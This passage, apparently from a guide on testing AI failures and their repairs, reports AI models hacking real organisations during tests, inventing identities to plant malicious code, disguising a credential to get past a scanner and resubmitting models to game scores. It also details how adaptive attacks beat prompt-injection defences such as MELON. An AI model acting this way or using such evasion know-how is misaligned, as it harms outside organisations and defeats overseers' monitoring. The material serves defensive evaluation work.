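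Specialists can also recognise a failure that the grader was not designed to detect. Suppose the assistant refuses to forward the salary file, but quotes two of the salaries when it declines the invitation, to explain why the file is confidential. A program that checks only whether the file left the company would record this as a pass. The few large disagreements between Bloom's judge and its human readers also suggest that specialists can catch what a grader misses, since some arose over highly technical transcripts and borderline behaviour.

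People from a neighbouring field may see gaps that insiders have stopped noticing, as the verification engineer did in OpenAI's public tests. An automated attacker pursuing a goal would have had no reason to look for clauses without a test, although a program could have counted them once someone thought to.

It is hard to say how much specialists find that programs miss. OpenAI reported that its program for testing Atlas had found strategies that its human testers had not, but it didn't say whether the human testers had found any that the program missed. A fair comparison would include both, and would give people and programs the same access to the agent's reasoning.

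At least some specialists should start work before they see the table of variations or what the attacker found, because otherwise they will probably just refine those attacks. They should record the attacks that failed as well as those that worked, so that others can tell an unexplored area from one that withstood testing. When a specialist finds a promising attack, a program can run it hundreds of times and generate variations in minutes.

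Human testers can try only a tiny fraction of the inputs a program can, and they tend to return to techniques that have worked before. They also rarely repeat a test exactly, which makes it difficult to compare a system before and after a fix using their results alone.

### Past records

Testers can also search past records to see whether the failure has already happened. This requires no new attacks, and it finds real events.

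On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began checking its own hacking tests for signs that its Claude models had reached the internet from environments meant to be sealed off. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the first day of the review and had identified the three incidents by the next day. The two organisations it managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

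Irregular, a firm that builds security tests for AI developers, had supplied the environment in each case. The model was instructed to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network and told that it had no internet access. It did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company knew.

In the first incident, four runs attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and gained access to several hundred rows of its data. In the second, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 outside systems installed it before the registry removed it about an hour later. In the third, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the system was real.

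Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This rate is a poor guide to how a model behaves once it has an open connection, because Anthropic selected runs where a connection was possible, and many may not have had one.

The first count was also too low. In September Anthropic explained that it had relied on an AI agent for the search, and that the agent had missed a set of transcripts of runs with internet access. Staff found them in August while assembling material for METR. They also found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which brought the total to seven runs.

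Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Checking that a search finds the known cases again is sensible, but it is weaker evidence that the search would find cases that look different. Anthropic discovered one way such cases can be missed when it tested new monitoring programs that read a model's chain of thought. The programs would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that it was in a simulation. The wider search did find that incident, but any search in which one AI reads another's reasoning has to guard against the same error.

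#### How a new diagnosis changes the search

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to a failure of the test set-up than of the models. By September, it held instead that the models had reasoned in a biased way about whether they were in a simulation and had pursued their task recklessly.

Part of the evidence came from showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without context. The copies classified 79% of the results as likely to have come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified this in only about 1% of its actions.

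Where testers should search depends on which of the two diagnoses is right. If the cause is a faulty connection, they should look at other environments with the same fault. If the cause is a readiness to explain away inconvenient evidence, they should look at any long task in which the model could gain an advantage by doing harm, regardless of who built the environment.

Anthropic also used the records to test variations. It reran Mythos 5 from points near its harmful actions, inserting a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but stopped in only 40% when three of its own turns came between the reminder and the action. The timing of a warning is evidently one of the dimensions to vary when testing for this class of failure.

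The incidents also revealed that Anthropic had never run a hacking exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope. When it built a simulated one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. In simulations of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true. This makes the 30% figure hard to interpret, but it still justifies continuing to look for the weakness in later models.

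### Other systems

Systems that share a component may share its faults. On 6 August, Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access during a test, and that the model had exploited a flaw in an outside service (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). A similar case involving Google followed in September. *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) attributes the breaches to a misconfiguration by Google's testing partner.

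Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, describes the three breaches. In one, the fictional target again shared its name with a real company, and Gemini guessed passwords until it got in. In the other two, it used login details it found exposed online. Google said the model stopped once it identified the companies as real.

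Given the repeated coincidence of names, Anthropic and Google may have used the same scenario. Neither could have seen this from its own records. A supplier such as Irregular works with several developers, so it is better placed than any of them to search for a fault in its environments.

Public disclosure is a slow substitute for that kind of search. Google's breaches happened in May, but Irregular didn't tell the company about them until late July, after the reports about Hugging Face, and Google confirmed them only when the Wall Street Journal asked. In May, OpenAI's agents also flooded the software library RubyGems with uploads, which wasn't disclosed until after the Hugging Face attack, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI AI agents were linked to a cyberattack on RubyGems*. In October, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had rated two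 of the four as critical, yet had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they occurred.

Outsiders may hold records that a developer has not examined. The research group Transluce found evidence that an agent, apparently OpenAI's, had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website. Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* reports that the tasks in the cases Transluce studied were unrelated to hacking, and that OpenAI was still investigating. If the attribution is right, a search confined to hacking tests would have missed this attempt.

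#### The UK AISI runs

A case at UK AISI also suggests that searching only for accidental internet connections is too narrow. In a routine evaluation from 25 to 28 July, before Anthropic had published anything, the institute deliberately gave agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of them, the institute counted a total of 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real people or organisations.

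The search of the records began when security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. They stopped the runs within about an hour, then reviewed all 122 using automated scanning and expert analysis. In the most serious sequence, the agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to win over the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of resulting harm.

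Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions. The other two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, so unsanctioned action occurred in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs (about 21%) and 1 of 35 Sol runs (about 3%). But these runs were not independent. One agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had created. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained line of activity. The figures are good evidence that the behaviour can occur and can spread between runs, but much weaker evidence of how often it would occur in a fresh run.

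The likely causes overlap with those at OpenAI. Errors in some of the prompts led the agent to believe there was no solution within the intended scope, a situation similar to the impossible tasks in ExploitGym. But in other runs the agents misbehaved even though they had the instructions they needed, so seemingly impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation.

UK AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour. It has also tested a newer system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for the weakness. In a simulated evaluation published in September, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

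### When to stop

Testers can always extend the search by adding another language or running the automated attacker for another night. They can track how many new weaknesses they find in each additional hundred runs, but a falling number may only mean that one method has found most of what it can. It helps to have two teams search for the same class of weakness separately and compare their lists.

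Biologists use this idea, known as capture-recapture, to count the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and later see what share of a second catch carries the mark. Suppose two teams examine the mail assistant. Team A finds 20 weaknesses and team B finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. Team B has thus found half of team A's weaknesses. If it has also found half of all the weaknesses there are, then its 15 must be half of the total:

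total ≈ (20 × 15) / 10 = 30.

Between them the teams have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different weaknesses, so about 5 remain unseen.

The teams first have to agree on what counts as one weakness. If one team lists every rewording separately and the other groups them by cause, the overlap is meaningless. The estimate also varies widely when the numbers are small. If the teams had found 8 weaknesses in common, the estimated total would have been 37.5, with 10 or 11 still unseen. With 12 in common, it would have been 25, with 2 unseen.

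A larger problem is that the estimate assumes the two searches are independent, so that a weakness found by team A is no more likely than any other to appear on team B's list. This assumption fails when the teams search in similar ways. Suppose the assistant has 60 weaknesses, 30 that appear in English and 30 that appear only in other languages, and both teams work in English. They could easily produce the two lists above, and their estimate of 30 would be right for English but would miss half of the total.

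The estimate also shrinks, though less, whenever some weaknesses are easier to find than others, because both teams find the easy ones and the overlap grows. If the teams had started from the same collection of known attacks and found 14 of the same weaknesses, the formula would give a total of about 21.4. They would have found 21 different weaknesses between them, so they would expect less than one more to remain.

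If the teams divide up the work, the estimate will be too high instead. When team A concentrates on invitations and team B on attachments, they may find only 3 of the same weaknesses, and the formula then gives 100. The most informative comparison is between two searches that cover the same class of weaknesses by different means, such as an automated attacker and a group of specialists. OpenAI ran both against Atlas. If it had published how many weaknesses each found and how many they shared, outsiders could have roughly estimated how many remained.

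The estimate also treats all weaknesses as equally important. One unseen way to leak the salary file would justify more searching than five unseen ways to make the assistant mislabel an appointment. Testers can make a separate estimate for severe weaknesses, but it would be based on even smaller numbers.

Anthropic's two searches of its records show how the calculation can mislead. The first found three incidents, and the second found those three and one more. The formula gives a total of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which would mean the searches missed none. But both searches relied on AI to read the transcripts, and Anthropic already knew of all four incidents before the second. METR's independent investigation should come closer to a separate second search. It has an initial term of eight weeks and access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

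## Testing whether a repair covers the class

Suppose that, after testers have listed the related weaknesses, the mail assistant's developer trains a filter to read everything arriving from outside the company and remove any instruction meant for an AI reader. The developer might claim that the filter stops the original invitation, stops other hidden instructions, withstands people trying to defeat it, leaves ordinary mail alone, or works in real offices. Each claim needs its own test, and passing an easy test is only weak evidence that the filter would pass a harder one.

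### Replaying the incident

The easiest test is to run the repaired system in the reconstruction where the old one failed. Before the repair, the assistant forwarded the dummy salary file in 13 of 20 replays. If it now forwards the file in none of 20, the repair has probably stopped this failure in this reconstruction. Testers should rerun the old version at the same time, in case something else in the set-up has changed. If the old version no longer fails either, the repaired version's clean record is not evidence that the repair worked. Even this simple test would have caught the faulty patch Microsoft released for Internet Explorer in September 2019, because the original demonstration of the flaw still worked after the patch.

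OpenAI tested a new monitor before it restored staff access to the long-running model that had posted its results in public. The monitor follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately, and it can pause the session and alert the user. For the test, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal environments in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

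OpenAI did not publish how many environments it replayed or how many actions the monitor caught and missed, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvement was. The model did not misbehave in every replay, which is a particular problem when testing a monitor. Only the runs with misbehaviour test whether the monitor catches it, and there may have been few of them.

OpenAI described three of the misses. In one, the model started a second coding session with looser permissions than it needed. In another, it noticed that a resource had disappeared, logged in to its user's other machines without a good reason, and tried but failed to get into other employees' machines. In the third, it ran a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out.

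These may all be low in severity judging by what happened, but the last two did little harm partly because the attempts failed, and a later attempt may not time out. Trying to enter colleagues' machines is also the same sort of behaviour that led OpenAI to withdraw the model. Testers should therefore record severity separately from whether the repair worked, and count a failure of the repair even when it does no harm.

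### Held-out variants

A filter could pass every replay of the incident by recognising one sentence. To find out whether it covers the whole class, testers set some variants aside before the developer starts work, and test the repair on them only once it is finished.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for this kind of test, RapidResponseBench. It simulates the situation of a developer who has seen one or a few successful jailbreaks and wants to block others of the same kind quickly. The benchmark uses six known jailbreak strategies, such as encoding a harmful request or approaching it gradually over a conversation, and an altered version of each. These are applied to three separate sets of 100 harmful requests. The first set supplies the examples the developer may see, the second tests the same strategies on new requests, and the third tests the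 altered versions.

A language model also wrote 1,000 imitations of the observed jailbreaks for each strategy. These were material for making the repair and played no part in the final test. Peng and colleagues compared five kinds of repair:

- further training for a filter, itself a language model, that screens requests before they reach the main model
- text-matching rules written by a language model
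- a simple statistical classifier that works on a numerical representation of the request
- a filter that sees the five most similar known attacks each time it judges a request
- extra text, added to the user's request, that is supposed to neutralise the attack

The retrained filter did best. Averaged over three target models, and with only one observed example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on the observed strategies and by 93.6% on the altered versions, which left 16 times as much of the original success on the altered versions. With a single example, the text-matching rules cut attack success more than fifteenfold on the observed strategies, but they lost much more of their effect on the altered versions than the filter did. A developer who tested only the observed strategies would have greatly overestimated the rules.

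About 12% of attacks succeeded against the filter across the two test sets combined when it was retrained without imitations, compared with about 1.3% when it was retrained with the full 1,000 per strategy. This is a good reason to search for variants before making the repair, provided the developer doesn't see all of them.

#### Who writes the variants

More recent work automates much of this cycle. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that starts from a single example of a failure and proposes descriptions of the requests that might trigger it. Each new description makes at most two changes to an earlier one. For every description, the system writes 20 harmful requests and 20 harmless counterparts. Ten rounds produce 50 to 60 descriptions. The agent sets aside about a tenth of them for the final test, choosing ones that differ clearly from the rest.

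Holding back whole descriptions from training is a harder test than holding back individual requests at random. If the mail assistant's developer trained the filter on 90 hidden instructions in calendar invitations and tested it on 10 more, the test would not measure how well the filter catches instructions hidden in attachments.

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues repaired a small Qwen model that was sycophantic, meaning it gave in when users wrongly contradicted it. The repaired model failed 5.3% of the time on the held-out descriptions. It was also wrongly defensive in 1.1% of the harmless cases, such as when the user pointed out a real mistake. But its score on a public sycophancy test written by other researchers improved only from 68% to 42%, where lower is better.

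The two tests measure sycophancy differently, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Still, the held-out requests came from the same agent as the training requests, which is a reason to get some held-out variants from someone else. For the mail assistant, the payroll manager's spreadsheet with its editable comments column would be a good variant to hold out.

Variants that testers consider unfamiliar are not necessarily harder for the model. When Zhang and colleagues tried a simpler repair method against a type of jailbreak, the repaired model failed on 19% of the variants that resembled its training data and on 12.7% of those chosen to be different. Testers can check how hard the variants are by running the unrepaired system on them. If it rarely fails, a low failure rate after the repair does not show that the repair worked.

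#### Choosing between several repairs

A developer will usually try more than one repair, which creates another problem for held-out tests. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) encountered this problem on a large scale in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had teams of five AI agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, look for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, jailbreaks and prompt injection, in small open models. Each team worked on one kind of failure for up to 48 hours, and its agents could see one another's results.

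The agents tried to raise a model's scores on three to five public tests of the failure. For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

share closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before).

A model that went from 0.40 to 0.85 would have closed 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75 of the gap between 0.40 and 1.00. The overall score was the geometric mean of the n test results, which is the nth root of their product, so an agent couldn't do well by fixing most of a class and neglecting the rest. Three results of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43, and a single result of zero makes the overall score zero.

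Each failure also had a held-out test that the agents never saw. It had to involve the same mechanism as the other tests but use new material. The one for prompt injection, for example, had the model act as an agent using tools. The top-scoring method beat the unrepaired model on the held-out test for all ten failures. But when the agents had only one public test to work on, the result did not generalise, as one would expect of a repair made from a single version of an incident.

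For each failure, Chen and colleagues then chose the leading method with the best held-out score for further testing. The best of several scores is likely to be partly luck, so it overstates how good the chosen method is. They therefore relied on a separate test that had not influenced the choice, in which Petri, the auditing tool, generated new scenarios and ran conversations of one, three and five turns. The chosen methods beat the unrepaired models for almost every failure and length of conversation. The gains also carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large.

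The same thing happens on a small scale if the mail assistant's developer tries four filters on the held-out variants and releases the best one. The developer then needs another set of variants, not used to choose between filters, to measure how well the released filter works. Rerunning a test until the result is good has a similar effect. A monitoring program caught cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a better score by chance.

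Another experiment shows how misleading a good score can be. The researchers restricted some agents to unusual ideas, and the best resulting repair for sycophancy scored higher than the ordinary one on the tests the agents were working on. But it did worse in the Petri audit, where it was barely better than no repair.

### An attacker who knows the repair

Held-out variants don't change in response to the repair. A real attacker can read about the repair, or learn what it blocks by trial and error, and change the attack accordingly. Testers imitate this with adaptive attackers, who know about the repair and try to get around it.

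Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection this way. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, typically using a fixed collection of known attacks or a general-purpose attack program that took no account of the defence. Nasr and colleagues used four approaches. Three were automated. One was guided by the model's internal calculations, one trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, and one repeatedly altered the most promising attacks and kept the best. The fourth was an online competition with more than 500 participants. For each defence, they picked the approach they thought most likely to work, and checked the successes by hand to rule out attacks that had only fooled the automatic scoring.

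| Kind of defence | Idea | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions | Mark or repeat the trusted request, or add text that discourages harmful answers | Above 95% against all three |
| Training on known attacks | Teach the model to resist attacks like those in its training data | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filter | Detect and block suspicious text | Above 90% against three, 71% against the fourth |
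| Hidden check | Run a secret test that an injected instruction should disturb | 95% against one; the other failed in every case tested |

Attacks can succeed more often when the attacker knows how the defence works. MELON, one of the hidden checks, runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless dummy task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same action both times, MELON attributes the instruction to the material the agent was reading rather than to the user. An automated attacker with no knowledge of this method got through 76% of the time. With full knowledge of it, the attacker got through 95% of the time by finding attacks that took effect only in the real run.

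On a selected subset of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants 100% of the time. The human figure counts a case as a success if any one of several hundred people managed it. This shows that determined people could succeed in every case, but not that a typical participant did better than the program.

The other percentages also need careful reading. Nasr and colleagues tested whether the defences could be broken, not how many resources that would take, and they gave their attackers plenty of computing power. The program attacking the filters could also see each filter's confidence score, which many outsiders could not. Each defence had its own test, so the table doesn't rank them. It does show that a low success rate on a fixed set of attacks is little evidence that a defence will resist adaptive ones. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt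 injection, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a standard benchmark, but adaptive attackers raised this to 96% in the same setting.

This casts doubt on how long the retrained filter in RapidResponseBench would last. Nasr and colleagues broke four other filters that were also models trained to recognise attacks, though they did not test this one. Peng and colleagues chose their altered jailbreaks without targeting any particular repair, and they acknowledged that attackers who knew how the filter worked might design something new. But they think a repair doesn't have to last, because the developer keeps watching for new attacks and retrains the filter each time one appears.

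Whether that is good enough depends mostly on how much damage each successful attack does before the developer reacts. A company can tolerate a few users getting a chatbot to swear while it retrains a filter, but it can't recall a salary file already sent to a stranger. Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response may be inadequate where a single output can do serious harm.

Training against adaptive attacks may produce sturdier repairs than training against a stored collection of attacks. Nasr and colleagues point to research on image recognition, where training gave meaningful protection only when it generated new attacks against the model as it learned, and only against the types of attack used. OpenAI's practice of retraining the Atlas agent on whichever attacks currently work is a step toward this.

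An adaptive test can't prove that a repair is secure, because a better attacker might still break it. A pass means that particular people or programs failed to break the repair with the knowledge, feedback and time they had. The result is hard to interpret unless the developer reports all of these details. For example, "we red-teamed the filter" could mean that someone spent an afternoon trying a list of old attacks, or that specialists who had read the filter's code spent a month attacking it.

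#### When nobody is attacking

Even when an incident has no outside attacker, the system itself may adapt to a repair. In another episode OpenAI described, the long-running model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner detected a login credential and blocked the model. The model then disguised the credential so that the scanner no longer recognised it, and said, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get round the scanner.

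Testers can look for such behaviour by giving the repaired system a task that it can complete only by getting past the new safeguard. They also have to give it enough time. The same model spent an hour finding the weakness that let it post on GitHub, so it would have passed a ten-minute test.

### Side effects

An assistant that refuses to read any mail would pass every test described so far. Testers therefore also need to check what the repair has made worse, using the same version of the system that passed the other tests.

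#### Harmless requests

The most common side effect of a repair is that the system refuses or blocks something harmless. The mail assistant's filter might delete "please confirm your meal choice by Friday" from an invitation because it is an instruction from an outsider. A filter that leaves a thousand newsletters intact might still damage half of all invitations, so the most informative tests are harmless cases that closely resemble harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues made a harmless counterpart for every harmful request for this reason.

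Peng and colleagues measured refusals on a public collection of real user requests. After retraining, their filter refused only slightly more of these requests, but its training had included harmless requests from the same collection, which they acknowledge probably helped. A developer who trains a filter on one company's mail should therefore test it on another company's.

Many of the injections that got past the filters in Nasr and colleagues' tests looked like ordinary business messages, and the filters could not have flagged them without also flagging many legitimate messages.

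OpenAI made the first version of its new safeguards deliberately cautious and later adjusted them to interrupt users less. It said the adjustment did not weaken the safeguards, but gave no figures. An adjustment like this changes the repair, so the results of earlier replays no longer fully apply and testers should repeat them.

#### Lost abilities

Retraining can also damage abilities unrelated to the incident. When Zhang and colleagues applied training settings that had worked for Qwen to a Llama model of similar size, the Llama model's score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning fell from 46% to 12%. Their agent avoided the damage by devoting 85% of the training to ordinary material, but that left little of it for the repair, and the sycophancy rate dropped by only a little over two percentage points.

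Chen and colleagues tried to rule out such damage by testing every repaired model on general knowledge, school mathematics and following precise instructions. They rejected a method if the model scored worse than before on any of the three by more than chance variation would explain. General knowledge scores held up in eight of the ten final repairs. Mathematics scores held up in seven, but fell by 10 points in the repair for reward hacking.

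Instruction-following fell after all ten repairs. After five of them, including those for jailbreaks and prompt injection, it fell by 9.5 to 12 points. The check still passed them because, with 200 test prompts, it could not reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of these drops could be chance, but if each result were an independent coin toss, all ten would fall about once in 1,024 tries. The results are not fully independent, since the ten repairs involved only five models and one set of prompts, but a real loss is the more likely explanation.

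Published descriptions of the study differ on how well the fixes preserved capability. Anthropic's summary says the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". The abstract of an earlier version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), says they preserved general capability, while the later version says they "largely" did, which is closer to the results. To judge how much capability a repair removed, a reader needs to know the smallest loss the test could have detected, as well as whether the repair passed.

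One of the agents' proposals suggests why instruction-following might suffer. The agent was repairing a model that abandoned correct answers when a user pressured it. It reasoned that training the model simply to ignore the pressuring text might teach it to ignore all added text, including a legitimate request to answer in a particular format. It therefore trained the model on pairs of statements that differed only in whether they were true, so that the model had to respond to the truth of the statement. It also included examples where the model should obey an added instruction. This was the best method the agents found for repairing deception, and it closed 82% of the gap, but instruction-following still fell.

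The mail assistant faces much the same risk. If training teaches it to distrust every instruction in a document, it may stop following the ones its user wants it to follow, such as a checklist she attached and asked it to work through. Testers can apply the pairing idea by putting the same sentence in a stranger's invitation and in the user's own request. The assistant should ignore the sentence in the invitation and act on it in the request.

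#### New failures

Fixing one kind of misbehaviour can encourage another. To guard against this in a later experiment, Chen and colleagues had agents work on all ten failures together. The agents, built on Claude Sonnet 5, repaired an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its usual safety training. The researchers rejected any method that made any of the failures significantly worse, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it more aware that it was being tested.

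The check on test awareness matters for every other result, because a repair that taught the model to recognise tests could pass them all without changing the model's behaviour in use. In about 60 hours, the agents tried more than 50 methods. The best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, while the released Opus 4.8 closed 72%. Chen and colleagues did not examine whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks, so a repair that passes the tests now might stop working after the model's next update.

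### Evidence from use

Once the repaired system is back in use, developers can check whether the failure has stopped. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access to the long-running model. This is encouraging, but access was limited, the company did not say how many sessions there were, and it could count only what its monitoring detected.

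A case from outside language models has a longer public record. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly passed school buses stopped with their red lights flashing. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes cars that stopped or began to stop for a bus and then drove on too early. Waymo had designed the cars not to hold up priority vehicles such as buses. According to the passage quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the software could classify the car as blocking the bus and make it drive on to clear the road.

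Waymo updated the software on 17 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers. On 10 December, Waymo filed a formal recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

The incidents continued. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 by the time of the recall. Five came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo assured the district that software updates were in place, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those five may have happened before the update of 17 November, but later ones came after it. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* reports at least 22 incidents in Austin, including one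 on 19 December in which an adult and a child were crossing the road. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining two more from 12 and 14 January 2026, and Talk1370, a local radio station, reported another on 25 March, while children were boarding.

NHTSA has since opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the repair was adequate. Most of the incidents the agency knows of happened after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

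These counts show that the repair did not end the problem, but they can't show whether it helped. The faulty software was on the road for about three months before the update, and the period since then is much longer. Suppose, with invented figures, that the cars illegally passed 20 buses in 10,000 encounters before the repair and 30 in 60,000 afterwards. Most of the incidents would have come after the repair, even though the rate had fallen from 1 in 500 to 1 in 2,000. To show whether the rate fell, Waymo would have to publish how often its cars met a stopped school bus in each period. Citations are even less complete, because someone has to see the violation and act on it.

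The later incidents may also have other causes. In the one on 12 January, a remote assistant (a person who advises the car from a distance) had given the car a wrong answer. Correcting the car's reasoning about whether it was in the way would not have prevented that. After the recall, Waymo worked with the Austin district to collect data on bus lights with different patterns and in different conditions, which suggests it was checking whether the cars recognised the signals reliably. Testing on a range of real buses before declaring the problem fixed might have exposed a problem with recognising the signals earlier.

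Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the regulator will both assess the repair and look for the causes of the later incidents. The update may have removed the fault Waymo described in its recall report, while the cars kept passing school buses for other reasons.

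## How many tests a claim of repair needs

Testers need more clean test runs to rule out a smaller remaining failure rate. In the mail assistant example, again with invented figures, testers replay the original invitation 40 times with the old assistant and 40 times with the repaired one. The old version, now running in an updated harness, forwards the salary file in 12 replays (30%), compared with 13 of 20 (65%) before. The repaired version never forwards the file.

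If the filter had made no difference, the rate would still be 30%, and the chance of 40 clean replays would be 0.7^40, or less than one in a million. So the filter almost certainly works to some extent on this invitation, but this calculation doesn't show how often it might still fail.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose the repaired assistant fails with probability p on each replay, and the replays are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n replays is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians look for the rate at which a clean record would be only 5% likely:

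(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 40 replays, this gives a 95% upper bound of 7.2%. If the true rate were higher, 40 replays would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Lower rates remain plausible, including 5%, which is one leak in every 20 such invitations.

A quick approximation is 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Here it gives 7.5%. Medical researchers call this the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it when no patient in a trial of more than 30 has suffered a particular side effect.

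The bound shrinks slowly:

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

A clean record is also weak evidence of a repair if the old system rarely failed. Suppose the assistant obeys instructions hidden in a meeting's guest list in only 2% of runs, and the filter never reads guest lists. The filter would have no effect on this weakness, yet there would be a 45% chance that forty runs were all clean (0.98^40).

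Showing that a rare failure has become rarer takes even more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, testers need about 3,679 runs of each version, according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026).

The same arithmetic applies to published results. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. That is a very good result, but even if the scenarios were independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be 2.3%.

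### Averages and near-copies

The 40 replays all used one invitation, so the 7.2% applies only to that invitation. To test the rest of the class, the testers run the repaired assistant once on each of 300 held-out variants. It fails on 9 of them, or 3%, with a 95% interval of about 1.6% to 5.6%.

That interval comes from Wilson's method, which works well with small counts. The textbook formula, based on the normal distribution, gives 1.1% to 4.9%. When there are no failures, it gives an interval of zero width, as if 40 clean replays had proved that the assistant never fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against intervals based on the normal distribution for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points.

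Sorting the variants by family, here the type of content that carries the instruction, changes the picture:

| Family | Variants | Failures | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachments | 60 | 8 | 13.3% | 6.9% to 24.2% |
| Everything else | 240 | 1 | 0.4% | 0.1% to 2.3% |
| All variants | 300 | 9 | 3.0% | 1.6% to 5.6% |

The filter seems to work on everything except attachments, and an attacker who discovers this gap will send only attachments. The 3% average is not the failure rate of either group, and it depends on how many attachments the testers happened to include. With 15 attachments among the 300, and the same failure rates in each family, it would have been about 1%.

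Published attack success rates can differ even more between settings. VentureBeat reported that a prompt injection attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded.

Each family therefore needs enough tests of its own. Even if all 60 attachment tests had passed, the upper bound for attachments would have been 4.9%. To bring it down to 1%, the testers would need 299 attachment tests with no failures.

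#### Counting independent tests

Rewording a test doesn't necessarily add a new one. Suppose the 300 variants are really 30 ideas, each in ten wordings. If the assistant resists one wording of an idea, it will probably resist the others. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here m is the number of variants in each group, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. Dividing the number of tests by the design effect gives the approximate number of independent tests they are equivalent to. With ten wordings per group and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 300 variants are equivalent to about 158 independent tests. If all ten wordings in each group always passed or failed together, the 300 would be equivalent to only 30.

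This could also affect the attachment result. If the eight failures are all rewordings of one instruction in a spreadsheet comment, the testers have found one gap, and the 13.3% mostly reflects how many rewordings they wrote. They should report how many different ideas failed as well as how many variants.

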